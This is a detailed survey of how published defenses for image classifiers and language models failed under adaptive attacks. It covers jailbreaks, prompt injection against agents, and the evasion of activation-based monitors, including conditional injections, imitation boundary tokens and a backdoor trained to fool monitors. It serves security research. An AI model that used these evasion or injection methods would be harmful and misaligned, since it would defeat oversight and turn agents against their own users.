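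The designers had added each defense to an existing classifier, so Croce and colleagues could measure what it contributed. Four of the nine defenses made the classifier less accurate under attack, by 1 to 5.5 percentage points. One made no difference. The other four added about 4 to 34 points to classifiers that had little or no robustness without them. The defense with the largest gain reached 33.7% accuracy under attack, about half the 69.7% its designers had reported, and needed 176 times as much computation per image. Across the nine, classification took 2 to 518 times as long.

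Slow defenses also take more computation to attack, which makes a weak test more likely. Several teams had avoided the extra computation by attacking the original classifier and then sending the altered images to the defended one. That attacker is oblivious by the definitions used earlier, even with full access to the classifier.

Some of these tests were weaker still because the teams had used AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that by default returns the original image whenever it fails. The classifiers were already fairly robust without the defense, so most of the images that reached the defense were unaltered. On AutoAttack's images, one defended classifier had an accuracy of 60.9%, which looked like an improvement on the 53.9% it had without the defense. When Croce and colleagues tested it on the altered images, including those that had failed to fool the undefended classifier, its accuracy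 was 52.2%.

### Why adversarial training held up better

The two defenses that Athalye and colleagues could not weaken both used adversarial training, which puts the attacker inside the training process. The standard version repeats two steps:

1. Attack the current classifier to find the allowed change to each training image that causes the largest error.
2. Adjust the classifier's parameters to reduce its error on the altered images.

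In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average, over training images x with labels y, of

max over allowed changes δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem. Training reruns the attack against the current parameters each time, so a change to the classifier that only defeats the previous round's images doesn't help for long. The detector that put adversarial images in a class of their own was instead trained on a static set of images, made by attacking an undefended network once. It learned to recognize those attacks and others made the same way, but it failed when someone attacked the trained network.

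Adversarial training also adds no rounding, randomness or cleaning step that would block the gradient. A gradient-based attack on the finished classifier therefore works as intended, which makes the designers' own measurements more trustworthy. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the standard version on CIFAR-10, and their experiments did not contradict its designers' claims.

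Adversarial training works poorly when the attack used to generate the training examples is weak. The classifier with thermometer encoding was trained against an attack that the encoding itself had weakened. When Athalye and colleagues used a better attack, its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Two of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues retested had the same problem. Accuracy under attack fell to 0.16% for the network that kept only its strongest signals and to 32% for the one that reconstructed deleted pixels. Adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network over 40%.

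Even when adversarial training works, it leaves many images unprotected. It also gives only limited protection against kinds of change not used in training, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Standard attack suites

Most researchers now measure robustness with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020. It combines several white-box and black-box attacks and needs little tuning. The 2026 paper *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* describes it as "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark" and builds its own defense on adversarial training.

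AutoAttack computes new images for every classifier, so it isn't a static attack set. But it follows the same procedure whatever the defense, so it omits the steps that made the retests succeed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, deals with this partly by excluding defenses that AutoAttack doesn't test well, including those that make random choices or run an optimization for each image. Its documentation, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, in case designers start fitting their defenses to AutoAttack.

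Defenses have improved slowly under these rules. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports accuracies of 27% to 64% under AutoAttack for defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, compared with the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 with a different attack. The same classifiers label 82% to 94% of unaltered images correctly, compared with over 99% for an undefended one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, RobustBench lists one 2020 defense at 60% accuracy on unaltered images and 29% under attack.

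### AI agents as attackers

Unless adaptive attacks can be automated, the number of skilled people willing to run them will always limit good testing. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work by asking them to break published image defenses. They narrowed over 600,000 papers down to 211 diverse defenses with public code. Most of that code still would not run after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified versions from a course on evaluating robustness. An agent succeeded if it cut a defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

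The agent worked through the same stages a person would. In the first version of the study, the best agent got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run as a single function and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a many-step attack on 11. The agent never correctly repaired a masked gradient in the last stage. It also failed on all 16 defenses written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because it kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. These failures show that the code was awkward to use and are not evidence that the defenses were robust.

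Results had improved by the final version later that year, in which Carlini and colleagues reported that their agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones. Those models are now more than a year old, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. Attacks in the first version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, cheap enough for a designer to run before publishing. Agents have also begun to invent attacks on language models. Those in *Claudini* (2026) wrote algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods, and the paper argues that this kind of search should be the minimum test for a new defense.

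## Language-model defenses retested against adaptive attacks

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) warned researchers who defend language models that attacks need to fit their targets. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, first released in April 2024, they attacked more than a dozen models with methods adjusted to each one. With GPT-4 as the judge, every model gave a harmful answer to all 50 test requests, although the judge had a false positive rate of about 20% on Claude 2.1.

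Their attack on Llama 2 Chat 7B shows how much the adjustments mattered. A hand-written prompt alone never worked. They added a string of 25 tokens to it and changed a few tokens at a time, keeping any change that made the model more likely to begin its answer with a word of agreement. This raised the success rate to 50%. Starting each search from a string that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%.

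Other models had different weaknesses. The interface for Claude models did not provide the probabilities that this search needs, but it let users write the opening words of the model's answer. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, was especially vulnerable to prompts that contained an example of harmful behavior to imitate.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses added to language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had worked on the image retests, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

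### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All of their attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose inputs that might get past the defense.
2. Score each input by how close it came to succeeding.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update whatever produces the proposals, and start again.

They ran this loop in four ways. The gradient version uses gradients to suggest which tokens to replace, as GCG does. This is less reliable for text than for images, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and text can only change by whole tokens. They used this version against only one defense.

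In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker is a language model without safety training. It reads the methods section of the defense's paper, then sends an input and receives the response and a score, repeating this for five rounds per session. After 32 sessions on a target, training adjusts the attacker's parameters to favor the kinds of attempts that scored well. Against one defense, Data Sentinel, the attacker's scores stayed low until it found a few partial successes by chance, then rose quickly as it refined them.

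The search version does not change the attacker's parameters and keeps a pool of past attempts. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads some of these attempts and the target's responses, then writes eight new ones. Another model grades each attempt from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries.

The last version was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

An automated attacker can also learn to get a high score without really succeeding. Against a defense called StruQ, one raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which exploits language models' tendency to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the apparently successful attacks by hand.

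### Four kinds of defense

Three of the defenses add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a prerequisite for the user's task, so the reminder didn't help. RPO, a defense against jailbreaks, adds a protective prompt optimized against a collection of attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

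Three other defenses retrain the model. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it on simulated injections to ignore instructions in the data portion of the input. The attack on StruQ worked in every case tested, usually by making the planted text look like instructions from the system's operator. Circuit Breakers, which alters the model's internal processing, also failed every time.

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that scan text for attacks. The first three are small language models trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. Many of the injections that got past the filters read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes.

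The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the input. If the model fails to repeat it, the model has probably followed instructions in the input instead. Its designers reported that it detected almost all attacks. Nasr and colleagues evaded it with text that redefined one classification task as another while still letting the model repeat the word. The main model then performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy.

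Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defenses against the search attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents handle tasks such as email and travel bookings while reading material that may contain injections. The static attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark. Unless the table lists another model, the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
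|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| MetaSecAlign (a retrained Llama 3.3 70B) | 73% | 5% | 96% | not applicable |

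The MetaSecAlign paper had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks, close to the 5% in the retest. The static rate of 1% mentioned earlier comes from using Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign together. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of even the static attack only from 30% to 28%.

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, but the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who used only the static attack would have concluded that the model was already safe and would have had no way to tell whether a defense helped.

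Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses made models no more robust. The Gemini results fit this conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting, a difference that is hard to attribute to the choice of 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini. They ran the search once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs, so some of the difference may disappear with more runs.

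PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard running, compared with 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's apparent strength may therefore come from blocking too much.

### What the attacker gains from knowing the defense

MELON makes it possible to distinguish what an attacker gains by knowing a defense's design from what the attacker gains by seeing the defense's responses. MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, such as sending a particular email, the instruction probably came from the material rather than the user.

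With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the static attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search with access to the agent's responses but no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find injections that worked only during the normal run. When the attacker also had MELON's paper and code, the success rate rose to 95%. The informed attacker soon learned to write conditional injections, which told the agent to act during the user's task but do nothing harmful when summarizing.

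Knowing the design therefore added 19 percentage points to the attacker's success rate. The other 53 points, from 23% to 76%, came from feedback, varied wording and up to 800 tries, and the experiment can't separate their effects. If the designer had kept MELON secret, the attacker would still have succeeded about three times in four.

### The human competition

Competitors could see the user's task and the action they had to trick the agent into taking. They wrote text to plant in the agent's material, then watched the agent's reasoning and actions. Nobody told them that a defense might be running. Each of the 40 challenges had a $200 prize for the shortest successful text, so competitors had a reason to keep refining attacks that already worked. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

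Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This compares a single run of the search with the combined efforts of up to several hundred people, each starting from their own ideas. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, roughly two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The competition is good evidence that the defenses could be beaten, but weaker evidence that a typical skilled person is better than an automated attack.

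The share of submissions that succeeded is harder to interpret. MELON reduced it for five of six model settings, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%, so it seems to have made attacks harder for people who didn't know about it. With Spotlighting, however, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Spotlighting itself probably didn't cause all of that rise, since competitors may have reused text that had already worked on the undefended version, or more skilled people may have tried the defended one.

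### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues chose the 12 defenses to cover a range of techniques, so, as with the thirteen image defenses, the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. They also left out a family of defenses, such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so the claim that none of the defenses is robust doesn't extend to that family. Their attack would have failed against them in most of the selected scenarios, because planted text can't change a plan the agent has already made.

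For each defense, the researchers used the attacks they thought most likely to work and followed the original evaluation where they could. This is a sensible way to find out whether a defense can be broken, but a poor way to rank defenses, because the success rates can measure different things. For example, the 98% attack success rate against RPO was measured on harmful requests, and the 71% rate against PIGuard on agent tasks.

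Although they assumed an attacker with ample computing power, the search attack needed little in practice. When it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense. The median was 37 for the model with MetaSecAlign, up from 14 for the ordinary version of the same model. That slows an attacker down, but 37 queries still take little computing power.

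A more serious limitation is that the tests gave the attacker information a real one often wouldn't have. Someone who plants instructions on a web page usually doesn't see how a stranger's agent responds, and may not know what the stranger asked it to do. They can practice on their own copy of the agent, but only if they can get one similar enough. The search also received each filter's confidence score, which is realistic for a filter the attacker can download and run, but less so for Model Armor, which is proprietary.

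### A reply from a defense's designers

The lead designer of MetaSecAlign has since responded with a new defense in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), written with one of the attack paper's main authors. The team accepts that adaptive attacks succeed against MetaSecAlign more than 95% of the time, and blames this on the weak, static injections simulated in its training and on the training formula.

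Each training example has a good answer g, which follows the user, and a bad answer b, which follows the injection. MetaSecAlign's training tries to increase

log [P(g | injected) / P₀(g | injected)] − log [P(b | injected) / P₀(b | injected)]

where P is the probability under the model in training and P₀ is the probability under the undefended model. This measures progress from the undefended model's behavior on injected text, which is exactly the behavior the designers want to remove. If an injection badly misleads the undefended model, even a modest improvement looks large, and training moves on too soon.

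SecPO changes the formula only by calculating P₀ on the same text without the injection, where the undefended model behaves well. Examples in which the injection had a strong effect now count as further from solved, so training focuses more on them.

Chen and colleagues also used adversarial training. For each example, a language model makes 240 attempts to find a working injection, and training uses the best one. They did this with Llama 3.1 8B, then used the saved injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. They tested the larger model on AgentDojo with the search attack that had broken MetaSecAlign, again allowing 800 attempts:

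| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| MetaSecAlign's method | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO with stronger injections | 0.0% | 8.8% |

MetaSecAlign's method removed over nine tenths of the problem when judged by the static attack, but almost none when judged by the search attack. *PISmith* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a smaller MetaSecAlign model, which static attacks rarely beat but a trained attacker almost always beat within ten tries.

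SecPO's result is more convincing than MetaSecAlign's original result because the attack had already broken SecPO's predecessor. Chen and colleagues also trained a separate attacker against the new model, and it succeeded on only 1.8% of a different set of tasks. However, the designers ran these tests themselves, and they assume that attackers can't use the model's parameters, even though those parameters are public. They argue that gradient attacks produce unreadable strings, which a simple filter can catch.

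The result also complicates a lesson that Nasr and colleagues drew from image classifiers, that training on attacks works only if the attacks are optimized during training. The Qwen model was trained on a fixed set of injections made for a smaller model, and they still helped a great deal. The strength of the training attacks may matter more than whether new ones are made for each model.

### Circuit Breakers

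Some designers have targeted a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, to avoid having to counter each new attack prompt. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model must represent harmful content internally before writing it, whatever the prompt, so a defense that trains the model to disrupt those representations shouldn't depend on which attack is used.

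They trained the model on two sets of text with two penalties, where a stands for the original model's activations and a′ for those of the retrained model:

- On harmful text, the penalty is the cosine similarity between a and a′, or zero if that is negative. It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
- On ordinary text, the penalty is the distance between a and a′.

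Circuit Breakers training pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction, which tends to make the output incoherent, and leaves other activations nearly unchanged. Nasr and colleagues group the method with defenses that train on known attacks, but Zou and colleagues offered it as an alternative to such training.

On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. One of the nine, an embedding attack, succeeded only 9.6% of the time. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and this attacker can set those numbers directly, including to values that match no real token. An attacker with that much freedom should almost always succeed, so the low rate was a hint that the attack was weak, like the implausibly high accuracies in some image papers.

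Later tests confirmed this. Derya and Sunar (2026) report in *Revisiting JBShield* that Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the embedding attack and succeeded 100% of the time against both released models. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, succeeded 95% of the time with one set of embeddings reused for every request. They attribute this to aiming for a long harmful answer, whereas the original attack tried to make the model begin with a short phrase of agreement.

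*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post from the research group Confirm Labs, makes the related criticism that every attack in the original evaluation tried to force a particular opening. The post reports that the defense was moderately vulnerable to a different opening, but this test used only one request, so it gives little evidence of how often the weakness appears. A white-box attack guided by the model's activations broke the defense easily, even when the attack text had to read fluently. This result also weakens the argument that a filter for unreadable strings would protect a model whose parameters are public.

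Few attackers can set a deployed model's embeddings, and Zou and colleagues called that threat model unrealistically strong. But Nasr and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning attack that needed only ordinary text, and it succeeded 100% of the time.

### Monitors that read activations

A monitor leaves the model unchanged and checks its activations for signs of harmful content. The simplest kind is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from harmful and harmless text. Zou and colleagues tested probes that stopped the model's answer when they detected harm. On Llama 3 8B, the better probe cut the average success rate over five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%. They noted that the attacker in these tests didn't know about the probe or try to fool it.

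Bailey and colleagues ran the missing adaptive test on the same model. With each monitor set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text, the better probes usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks, including GCG and PAIR. The team then searched for inputs that produced a harmful answer while keeping the monitor's score low, much as Carlini and Wagner had done against image detectors. In many cases, detection fell from 100% to 0% while the jailbreak still worked about 90% of the time.

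Embedding attacks produced the strongest results. The team also attacked with real tokens, using only the model's output probabilities and the monitor's score. These attacks fooled every probe to some extent, but less completely than the embedding attacks did. The team tried them on only 20 requests and optimized a separate attack for each.

Keeping the type of monitor secret may not help much. Some of the monitors were anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activations look like and flag anything unusual. Inputs optimized to fool an anomaly detector also fooled probes that read the end of the prompt, even though the attacker had never targeted those probes. Bailey and colleagues suggest that fooling the detector moves the activations in among the harmless ones, where a probe can't distinguish them either. Inputs optimized to fool the probes did not fool the anomaly detectors.

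They also let the defender respond. After each attack, they retrained the monitor on that attack and all the earlier ones, then attacked again. The monitor always learned to catch every attack it had seen, but after more than 70 rounds the attacker could still find a new one that it missed. More rounds might eventually have left no successful attacks to find, but the team saw no clear sign of improvement.

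In another experiment, the attacker planted a backdoor in a model and trained it so that a set of monitors would classify the backdoor's activations as normal. The defender then trained new monitors on the finished model, but the backdoor still evaded new monitors of the types the attacker had prepared for. The attacker controlled all of the model's training, which is far more access than a user has.

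Evading a monitor can make a model's output less accurate. When Bailey and colleagues made a model write database code without activating a monitor for such code, more of the code was wrong. Attackers who need accurate answers to hard questions may therefore find it harder to evade monitors than those who only need the model to comply.

Another monitor, HiddenDetect, measures how similar a prompt's activations are to a direction associated with refusal. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested it against an attack that kept this similarity low. The attack got harmful answers 81% of the time from Llama 2 and 90% from Vicuna, and HiddenDetect detected almost none of the attack prompts.

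### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield checks a prompt's activations for two signals, one suggesting that the content is toxic and the other that the prompt is a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both signals are above their thresholds. Its designers tried an attack that weakened the toxic signal and strengthened the jailbreak signal, and reported a success rate of 0%. According to Derya and Sunar, the designers didn't describe the attack's objective in detail or publish code for it.

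Derya and Sunar built their own attack on Llama 3 8B in stages, keeping GCG's method of replacing tokens but changing what it optimized. An attack that suppressed only the model's tendency to refuse succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because JBShield caught nearly every prompt. Suppressing only the toxic signal evaded JBShield, but the model then gave a harmful answer just half the time. Combining the two goals worked best, succeeding up to 53.4% of the time.

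That figure leaves out requests for which the search produced no candidate attack. Counting those as failures, the attack succeeded on 47 of 100 requests. The jailbreak signal stayed above its threshold in every case, but the defense requires both signals, so suppressing the other one was enough. JBShield also has a second stage that adjusts the model's activations, and with that stage running the success rate was 30.7%.

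Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations line up with the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. It takes this measurement at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives a list f of 15 numbers. It then calculates how far f is from the average list μ for ordinary prompts:

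d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Σ records how much each of the 15 numbers normally varies and how they vary together, so an unusual combination counts as distant even if each number is normal by itself. RTV calculates a prompt's distance d separately from harmless prompts and from plain harmful ones, which the model would usually refuse. It flags prompts that are far from both groups, using a threshold that flags about 5% of ordinary prompts.

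At that threshold, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had broken JBShield. This static test was easy because Derya and Sunar had designed RTV after studying how those prompts changed the activations. They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its measurements and threshold. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

Derya and Sunar explain the low rate by a conflict between the attacker's goals. The attacker has to push the activations away from their normal alignment with the refusal direction to stop the model from refusing, but has to preserve that alignment to look harmless. This explanation is a better reason for confidence than a low success rate alone. However, the search was limited to 600 steps per prompt and used 515 on average, so many attempts ran out of steps, and a longer search might succeed more often.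 They also tested only one model and did not try embedding attacks.

A real attacker could avoid the conflict by choosing another method. Both adaptive attacks on RTV added strings of tokens to a request, as GCG does. RTV did much worse against PAIR's ordinary-language jailbreaks, missing 21 of 50 (42%) even though nobody had adapted them to RTV. JBShield missed only 23% of PAIR's prompts. An attacker who knew that a system used RTV could therefore start with PAIR's prompts and adapt them to RTV, which Derya and Sunar did not test.

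## Prompt-injection defenses for agents: which failed and which held

An AI agent can send email, move money or run programs, so a successful prompt injection can make it harm its own user. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses such as MELON and MetaSecAlign stopped nearly all static injections but few adaptive ones. Several other teams have also compared the two kinds of attack on agents. Some designers instead accept that an attacker may fool the model, and they limit what it can then do.

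### Eight defenses and an attacker with full access

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on two small agents, built on Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. The 100 test cases came from an existing benchmark. Half the injections were instructions to do direct harm, such as making a payment, and half were instructions to collect private data and send it to the attacker. The attacker could see the parameters of both the agent and the defense, and used them to optimize a string of tokens placed next to the planted instruction.

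The team optimized its attack strings differently for each defense. To get past a detector, a string had to lower the detector's score as well as make the agent act. One filter flagged text to which a language model assigned low probability, so the team used a method that writes more readable strings. Another defense paraphrased incoming text, which normally destroys an optimized string. The team used two strings against it, one that made the agent obey and another that made the paraphraser reproduce the first.

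The benchmark's own injections succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent without a defense, and 12% of the time after the model was trained on injections it had resisted. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense tested on either agent. One detector on the Vicuna agent caught 61% of the benchmark's injections but only 1% of the adaptive ones.

These numbers don't show how much the defenses helped, because that would require comparing optimized attacks with and without each defense. On the Llama agent, the original injections succeeded only 9% of the time without a defense, and an optimized string would probably have raised that rate too. Zhan and colleagues also didn't check whether the defended agents could still do ordinary tasks. But the study shows that none of the eight defenses reliably stops an attacker with full access.

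### The choice of injected task

StruQ and SecAlign (a predecessor of MetaSecAlign) use reserved tokens to mark where the instructions end and the data begins. They delete these tokens from incoming data to prevent attackers from forging the boundary. Jia and colleagues got around this by using ordinary tokens whose embeddings are closest to those of the reserved tokens.

They also tested seven kinds of injected task, including spam detection and grammar correction, instead of relying mainly on one instruction as the designers had. They scored from 0 to 1 how well the model performed the attacker's task:

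| Defense | GCG in the designers' test | GCG with seven kinds of task | GCG with imitation boundary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

For StruQ, most of the rise came before Jia and colleagues used what they knew about the boundary tokens. The wider range of tasks probably explains much of that rise, although the two teams' tests may have differed in other ways. A test on a narrow range of tasks can therefore be as misleading as a static one. GCG is slow, so the two retest columns come from only 50 cases.

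Some defenses failed even against attacks that were not adapted to them. OpenAI trained GPT-4o Mini to give developers' instructions priority over text from other sources, but a hand-written attack scored 0.68 on one benchmark and 0.75 on another. Attention Tracker, a detector, caught every hand-written injection on the first benchmark, but 66% got through when Jia and colleagues optimized the injections against it, and 96% did when they could also reword the injected instruction.

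StruQ and SecAlign also lowered the model's score on the benchmark's normal tasks, from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign.

### Attacks built for Gemini and Claude

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google tested a harder attack, in which a single planted text had to make Gemini send out private information, such as a passport number, in many conversations the attacker had never seen. Creating a highly successful text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 still cost less than $10.

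Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections paired with safe responses. Of 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0, 92% succeeded against that model and 18% succeeded against Gemini 2.5. Google also ran new attacks against Gemini 2.5. In one, TAP, a language model writes injections, keeps the most promising ones and refines them. Another adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that help.

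| Scenario | Attack | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

The training nearly eliminated the random-token attack but was much less effective against attacks written in ordinary language. Against TAP, it helped less in the calendar scenario than in the email one, perhaps because Google had left the calendar tool out of the training data. After training, the best text that TAP found for the calendar scenario still worked 94.6% of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with the 18% rate, which covers many attacks and five tools, but anyone who saw only the fall from 92% to 18% would not have known that TAP was still so effective in the calendar scenario.

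TAP did much worse in that scenario when Google followed the retrieved text with a warning not to reveal the user's private information. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. Because the warning is specific to the goal of these attacks, it may do less against an injection with a different goal, such as deleting files. It could also stop an agent from sharing information with people the user wants to have it.

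A government test from January 2025 allows a cleaner comparison because it changed only the attacks and kept the same model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the tasks and tested them on others, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that the team had not designed them for.

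CAISI repeated each attack 25 times on five injected tasks, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the attack would have succeeded at least once in nearly every case. In some cases the attack must therefore have failed almost every time, and repeating it further would have gained little.

### Learning from failed attempts

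*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML conference, measured how much an attacker gains from having a record of its failed attempts. One language model attacks another in 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defender helps decide whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker controls the author rebuttal. The attacker has access to all its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender starts each attempt with no memory of previous ones.

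Three models played each role across 945 contests. On the first attempt, attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 attempts, the rates reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively, and were still rising when the contests ended. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

An attacker with 15 tries will usually do better than one with a single try, even without learning anything between tries, so the team ran a control on three scenarios. All attackers in the control had 15 tries. Those that could remember earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that couldn't won none of 36. The attackers' success in these scenarios came from learning, whereas in the test of plain requests to Llama 2 described earlier it came from repetition alone.

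The one-round and 15-round results differ partly because Jain and colleagues had revised the scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. The defenders had no real tools, and code scored them on what they wrote.

The team also replayed the inputs from 62 contests that the attacker had won, without changing them. They worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten, but only 12% against the other two. A static attack set collected from one model may therefore make a different model look much safer than it is.

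*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defenses for agents running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged across the defenses, the most successful static attack on each worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Static attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time.

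The true gap between the static and adaptive rates is probably smaller. The static rates come from 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, which had been picked for their vulnerability.

The paper that introduces RETA argues that these defenses fail because they check whether a text looks like an injection, and an attacker can always reword it. RETA instead trains the model to reason, before each action, about whether that action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, though the test had only 40 cases, so that means at most three successes per attack.

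He and colleagues also found that training on an automated attacker's injections can make a model more vulnerable. Their attacker kept reusing two templates, and after the model had trained on its output, the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. SecPO's results suggested that training needs strong attacks, and this experiment suggests that it also needs varied ones. RETA therefore rewards its training attacker for finding new strategies.

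### One task under CaMeL and Progent

All these defenses depend on a model to ignore planted instructions or on a detector to recognize them. Progent and Google DeepMind's CaMeL instead use ordinary code to control which actions an agent can take.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain CaMeL with a short task: find Bob's email address in a channel's messages and send him the note "Meeting at 3pm." Suppose an attacker, Eve, has planted an instruction in those messages to send her all of the user's email. An ordinary agent reads the messages and then decides what to do next, so Eve's text can influence the decision. CaMeL makes the plan first:

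1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but not the messages. It writes a short program that reads the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends the note to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no access to any tools.
4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may see it.
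5. Before sending the note, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

Eve's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything, and the program has no step that sends her the user's email. But Eve could plant a message that gives her own address as Bob's. The program would then run as written, with the wrong recipient. A policy can stop this by refusing any address that came from an untrusted message. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL blocks. However, Bob's real address comes from the same messages and is also labeled untrusted, so this policy would block the legitimate task too unless the user approved it.

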